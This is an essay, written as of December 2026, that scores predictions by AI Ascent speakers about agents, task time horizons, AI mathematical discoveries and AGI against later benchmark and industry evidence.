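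Almost any AI could meet their definition, because it doesn't specify which things an AI must figure out, how often it must succeed or how much help it may have. A chess program could qualify by figuring out chess moves, and even a good agent can be hopeless at a job it has never seen. Grady and Huang anticipated this objection, writing "We are investors" and offering a functional definition that would not settle philosophical debates. They also suggested a practical test, which they credited to the investor Sarah Guo, of whether you can hire an agent to do the job.

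That is a fair question for someone deciding what to build, but it supports a much smaller claim than the essay's title. The essay's example shows the difficulty. A founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches LinkedIn, switches to conference talks on YouTube, checks who has a real following on Twitter, and looks for people who have been posting less and may be tired of their jobs. After 31 minutes, it recommends one person and drafts an email to her.

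The search is impressive if it happened as described. But the story ends before she answers the email, so nobody can tell whether the agent chose well. A bad hire may take a year to discover, whereas a failing program produces an error message within seconds. Grady and Huang conceded that agents sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

### How long a task can agents finish?

The essay also made a testable prediction. Grady and Huang estimated that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes and expected that time to double every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach eight hours after four doublings, or 28 months, in May 2028. Their dates for a year's work (2034) and a century's work (2037) are slightly later than the same calculation gives.

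They took the growth rate from METR's time horizon measure. METR gives agents software tasks, estimates how long each takes a human expert, and fits a curve showing how success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do. The 31 minutes in the recruiting story is how long the agent worked, so it cannot be placed on METR's scale.

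Later that January, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and newer estimates. METR still found a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of rate greatly changes the forecast.

| Doubling time, starting from 30 minutes in January 2026 | 8 hours | A working year (2,000 hours) | A working century |
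|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as in the essay | May 2028 | January 2033 | late 2036 |
| 131 days, METR's rate since 2023 | June 2027 | spring 2030 | September 2032 |
| 89 days, METR's rate since 2024 | January 2027 | December 2028 | summer 2030 |

The starting point matters as much as the rate. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%. The essay's half-hour is therefore close to an 80% figure. The gap between the two GPT-5 figures is about two and a half doublings, or 17 months at the essay's rate.

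Even 80% is a generous definition of "reliably", because an agent with that success rate will get five tasks in a row right only about a third of the time. The 50% figure is an average across tasks. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A customer who knows which tasks the agent always gets right can safely use it for those, but finding out takes testing.

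At 50% success, agents passed the eight-hour mark almost at once. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and had timed people on only five of the 31 that were meant to take eight hours or more. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she already thought that forecast was too cautious.

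METR added much longer tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was 3.6 months, roughly half what Grady and Huang had assumed.

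Agents look much less capable on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside their own companies. He projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, both shorter than the half-hour that Grady and Huang took as their starting point in January.

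Naam estimated the benchmark side from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some tasks in a real company may also be impossible for anyone. But those problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while researchers at OpenAI often start without knowing what a good result would look like. METR also observed in a January note that most projects lasting months require people to work together, which its tests don't include. A forecast of "a century's work by 2037" is therefore hard to interpret, even if the curve continues.

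### The year of agents, in 2024 and in 2026

Huang based her 2024 prediction partly on two examples. The first was Klarna, a Swedish payments company whose AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service inquiries. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Huang called this the rule rather than an exception. She didn't mention that Sequoia was Klarna's largest shareholder.

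In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people for customer service again. He said it had focused too much on cost, and quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant, and later that year raised its estimate of the assistant's workload to that of 853 human agents. The assistant handled routine questions well, but customers still wanted to be able to reach a person. Huang had expected AI agents to make that unnecessary.

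Her second example was "entirely self-contained AI software engineers", seen in demonstrations on Twitter. She almost certainly meant Devin, which the startup Cognition had introduced eight days before the conference. Cognition reported that Devin fixed about 14% of the bugs in SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. Researchers at the lab Answer.AI spent a month with Devin and gave it 20 tasks. They reported in January 2025 that it had completed three, failed at 14 and produced unclear results on three. The failures were hard to predict, and some took the researchers longer than doing the job themselves would have.

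In April 2026 Huang said that 2026 was the year of agents, and this time evidence from coding supported her claim. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

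Her 2024 prediction was therefore about two years early for software, and it remains early for work that depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) likewise found no model that met the standard her organization, Epoch AI, expects of employees.

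Programmers have found agents worth using despite such failures, because many coding mistakes are easy to catch and undo. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu joked that when an agent does something that would get a person fired on the spot, he responds by starting a thousand more.

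## What speakers predicted about AI progress, and what happened

Speakers at AI Ascent talk about the future all day but seldom attach a date or a number to it. These are the clearest exceptions:

| Speaker | Prediction | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonya Huang, 2024 | Models given time to think will reason and plan better | March 2025 | Right |
| Sonya Huang, 2024 | AI will move into high-stakes uses such as hospitals and defense | March 2025 | Right about the direction, early on reliability |
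| Sonya Huang, 2024 | Computation will begin shifting from training to inference | End of 2024 | Impossible to score |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | Agents will do real work, especially coding | End of 2025 | Right, with weeks to spare |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AI will make discoveries | End of 2026 | Right |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | Robots will create serious economic value | End of 2027 | Open |
| Jeff Dean, 2025 | AI can work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer | About May 2026 | Right for well-specified coding, early for the rest of the job |
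| Jeff Dean, 2025 | Robots will start to do 20 useful things in an ordinary room | May 2027 | Open |
| Greg Brockman, 2026 | AI will take over computer work as it took over coding | End of 2026 | Early |
| Greg Brockman and Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AI is 80%, or three quarters, of the way to AGI | None | Impossible to score |

### Sonya Huang's forecasts for 2024

Sonya Huang's best prediction was that language models would get better at planning and reasoning "over the next year". She made it in the opening talk, in reply to critics who said the models only parroted patterns in text, and pointed to new research that was giving models time to think.

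The research concerned inference-time compute. An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps, so a hard problem gets more calculation, and the model can drop a mistaken approach before it answers. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said at the 2025 conference that some problems deserve 10,000 times as much computation as others (Sequoia Capital, *LIVE*, 2025).

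Huang told the audience that Noam Brown of OpenAI would say more later that day. Brown had helped build the first poker programs to beat top professionals. He has said that letting one think about a hand for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger.

OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, six months after the conference. It reported that the full model solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites an index of AI performance on about 40 benchmarks that has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived, though other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller change.

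Huang's prediction came true well before her deadline. She had unusually good information, since Sequoia owned part of OpenAI and one of the researchers working on the problem was about to speak. Her prediction was partly a report on work already under way, which makes it less impressive as a forecast, though more useful to a listener.

Her prediction about high-stakes uses was less specific. She expected AI to spread from consumer apps, where an occasional wrong answer does little harm, to areas like hospitals and defense. She said new techniques could sometimes bring language models close to "five nines", an engineering term for working 99.999% of the time.

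Customers in health care and defense did arrive. In August 2024 the US health system Kaiser Permanente offered an AI note-taking tool to doctors at its 40 hospitals, and that December OpenAI announced that it would work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. But hospitals adopted AI for a task where a person could catch its errors. The note-taking tool makes far more than one mistake in 100,000, so a doctor checks the notes before they go into a patient's record.

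Huang gave no starting figure for his third prediction, that computation would begin shifting from training models to running them (inference). Nvidia estimated in February 2024 that inference already accounted for about 40% of its data center revenue. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on running models for users. Estimates of inference's share can therefore differ depending on whether they use a chip supplier's revenue or an AI lab's spending.

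Inference has grown since then. Wiblin puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and its gross margin on serving models at more than 70%. At that margin, it would have been spending up to $14 billion a year on serving customers, twice OpenAI's entire computing bill for 2024. But training budgets grew too, and training is now harder to separate from inference because labs train reasoning models by having them generate huge numbers of trial answers.

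### Altman's three years

In another session of the 2025 conference, recorded in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), an audience member asked Altman where most of the value would come from over the next 12 months. He gave what he called an "off the top of my head kind of guess". Agents would do work in 2025, with coding the dominant category. In 2026 he expected AI to discover new things, "maybe" including some very large scientific discoveries. In 2027 robots would go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value".

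For most of 2025 he looked wrong about agents. Wiblin recalls that in October people still found them too unreliable to use, and that Karpathy called them slop and thought they needed another decade. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of December thousands of programmers were giving it whole projects to do, and Karpathy had changed his mind. Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026) that coding agents had gone from writing 20% of a user's code to 80% in December.

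The first strong evidence for Altman's 2026 prediction came from geometry. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Some other grids do slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs.

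OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians in advance and published their reactions. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, called it a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

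In October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about networks in which each link connects two points, and choosing a color for one point leaves exactly one acceptable color for the other. The conjecture is that, with enough colors, it is NP-hard to tell a network where almost every link can be satisfied at once from one where almost none can. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

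A known method for splitting a network into two groups, with as many links as possible between them, always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. One consequence of the proof is that guaranteeing any more than that is NP-hard. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

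*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the whole release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, including Unique Games, OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, but at least three of the results were important enough to earn a person a Fields Medal.

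Altman was therefore right about 2026, including the part he had hedged with "maybe". He had also said that discoveries matter economically because lasting growth comes from better scientific knowledge and from putting it to use. That growth will take longer. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games proof for as long as he had known her, told him it read like something written on psychedelics.

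Altman's prediction about robots has another year to run, but people will clearly disagree about whether it came true. When he spoke, factories were installing about half a million industrial robots a year, and Waymo's driverless taxis were giving 250,000 paid rides a week. If those count, robots were already more than a curiosity when he made the prediction. The prediction is much harder to fulfill if he meant general-purpose machines that work among people.

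Dean's robot forecast is also hard to check. He thought that in "a year or two" robots would start to be able to do 20 useful things in a messy place like the conference room, but he didn't name the 20 things or say how often a robot had to succeed. In October 2025 the startup 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Even if the robot did 20 useful things for a customer, that might not settle whether Dean was right, because staff could have steered it through some of them.

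### Dean's junior engineer

Another member of the 2025 audience asked Dean how far away AI was from working around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. "Not that far," he said. His interviewer, Sequoia's Bill Coughran, asked whether that meant six weeks or six years, and Dean said it was "probably possible in the next year-ish". Sequoia Capital left out his qualifiers when it introduced the recording, calling his answer "a bold prediction" that such systems would exist within a year.

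He also said that besides writing code, an AI engineer would have to run tests, find the causes of slow performance and learn to use the tools that human engineers use.

Brockman described almost exactly that in April 2026, shortly before Dean's deadline. An engineer at OpenAI had written a design for a complicated optimization and meant to give it to his team as a week's work. Instead, he gave it to a model one evening. By morning the model had built the system, measured where it was slow and revised it several times until it ran fast. The engineer had got nothing useful from several earlier models. Brockman was describing his own company's product, but METR's tests of long software tasks are consistent with his account.

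Agents also made mistakes that a careful beginner would avoid. Karpathy had an agent build an app in which people signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe. The agent matched payments to users by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would pay and receive nothing. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he compared agents to interns with excellent recall who still need someone else's judgment.

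Hong found that no model had met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task in November 2026. Staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, but the models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. The test doesn't refute Dean, because he was asked about junior engineers and Epoch AI's employees are researchers, which is a higher standard. It does show that much of a skilled job remains after the coding is done.

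### How close is AGI?

Lin asked Brockman at the 2026 conference whether he agreed with Grady and Sonya Huang that AGI had functionally arrived. Brockman said OpenAI had a formal definition but that "everyone has their own intuitions about what AGI is". He thought AI was about 80% of the way there. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, put it at about three quarters.

The numbers sound close, but neither man gave a scale, so no future event could show that Brockman's 80% was wrong in April 2026. The implied arrival date for AGI also depends on the scale. If he meant that 80% of the time from OpenAI's founding in December 2015 to AGI had passed, AGI would arrive in late 2028. If he meant that models could handle tasks 80% as long as those AGI would need to handle, they would close the gap in about five weeks at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If he meant that models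 had 80% of the abilities people have, the remaining fifth could be the hardest and take decades.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That definition would help a little in checking Brockman's 80% figure, because someone could list the kinds of work, weight them by what people pay for them and test AI on each. Brockman offered the figure as a personal impression.

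Hassabis has been more specific elsewhere. He told a reporter in May that he still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In a later interview he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. A dated probability is better than a claim that AI is some percentage of the way to AGI, but Hassabis would have to make many such forecasts before anyone could tell whether his odds were good. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

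Brockman's one claim with a deadline was that the jump from 20% to 80% in coding was happening across "all computer work this year". This was almost certainly too early. Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and he forecasts only 12% for 2027. The comparison is rough because those figures include jobs done without a computer. But they also count any help from AI, whereas Brockman was talking about AI doing most of the work.

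### Why mathematics and code came first

In his 2026 talk, Karpathy gave a good explanation for this uneven record. He said that traditional software automates what a programmer can specify, while today's models automate what somebody can verify. A lab has a model attempt a problem many times while a program checks the answers, and training then strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Tests can check code and Lean can check a proof, but most office work has no such check.

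He called the result "jagged". His example was a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. Leading models could reorganize a 100,000-line program, but they advised walking because the car wash was so close.

Verification is only part of the explanation, because labs also choose what to work on. Karpathy had read that GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. Coding gets even more attention. Wiblin points out that programmers are expensive, so companies will pay well for AI that can do their work, and that better coding helps the labs speed up their own research.

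On this account, a forecast about AI is most likely to be right when a computer can check the work and a lab strongly wants it done. Altman's guesses about coding and discovery meet both conditions. Brockman's guess about all computer work meets the second much better than the first. Karpathy himself went further and told the audience that ultimately "everything is automatable", though he gave no date. He included writing, which a panel of AI judges might grade.

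### How other forecasters did

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

AI seems to have advanced faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Altman's offhand guess about discoveries was almost three decades closer than the researchers' median answer.

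Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters did well when they looked only a year ahead. Their median guess for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their worst miss was 20 percentage points, on a test of hacking skill. These results can still fit with Todd's findings, because the FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026. A forecaster could have been almost exactly right about 2025 and still have expected far too little of 2026.

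*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, included many numerical predictions, which made it much easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised that estimate to 75%. At 65%, progress they expected to take a year would take about 18 months. No speaker at AI Ascent has publicly given enough figures for a similar calculation.

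Todd suggests correcting for company leaders' optimism by assuming that whatever they expect in six months will take between six and 18. Sonya Huang is an investor, but the rule also works for her 2024 prediction about agents. She expected it to come true in nine months, and useful coding agents took 21. The rule is less helpful over longer periods. The robots Altman predicted were up to 32 months away, so tripling the wait would delay them until 2033.

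The speakers also had fewer independent successes than the table lists. Altman's prediction about agents and Dean's about a junior engineer both came true because coding agents improved so much in December 2025, and both would have failed if that improvement had come a year later. Sequoia Capital features a selection of the talks, but it posts them before anyone knows how the forecasts will turn out, so it could not have chosen them for their accuracy. The choice of speakers affects the results more, because forecasts from a group made up mostly of people who build and fund AI will do well in years when AI moves quickly.

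Some of the speakers can also make their own forecasts come true. Altman predicted discoveries, and OpenAI's models then made them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each published result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for $400,000 to $4 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Altman has less control over whether robots earn serious money by the end of 2027, because that also depends on manufacturers, safety regulators and customers.
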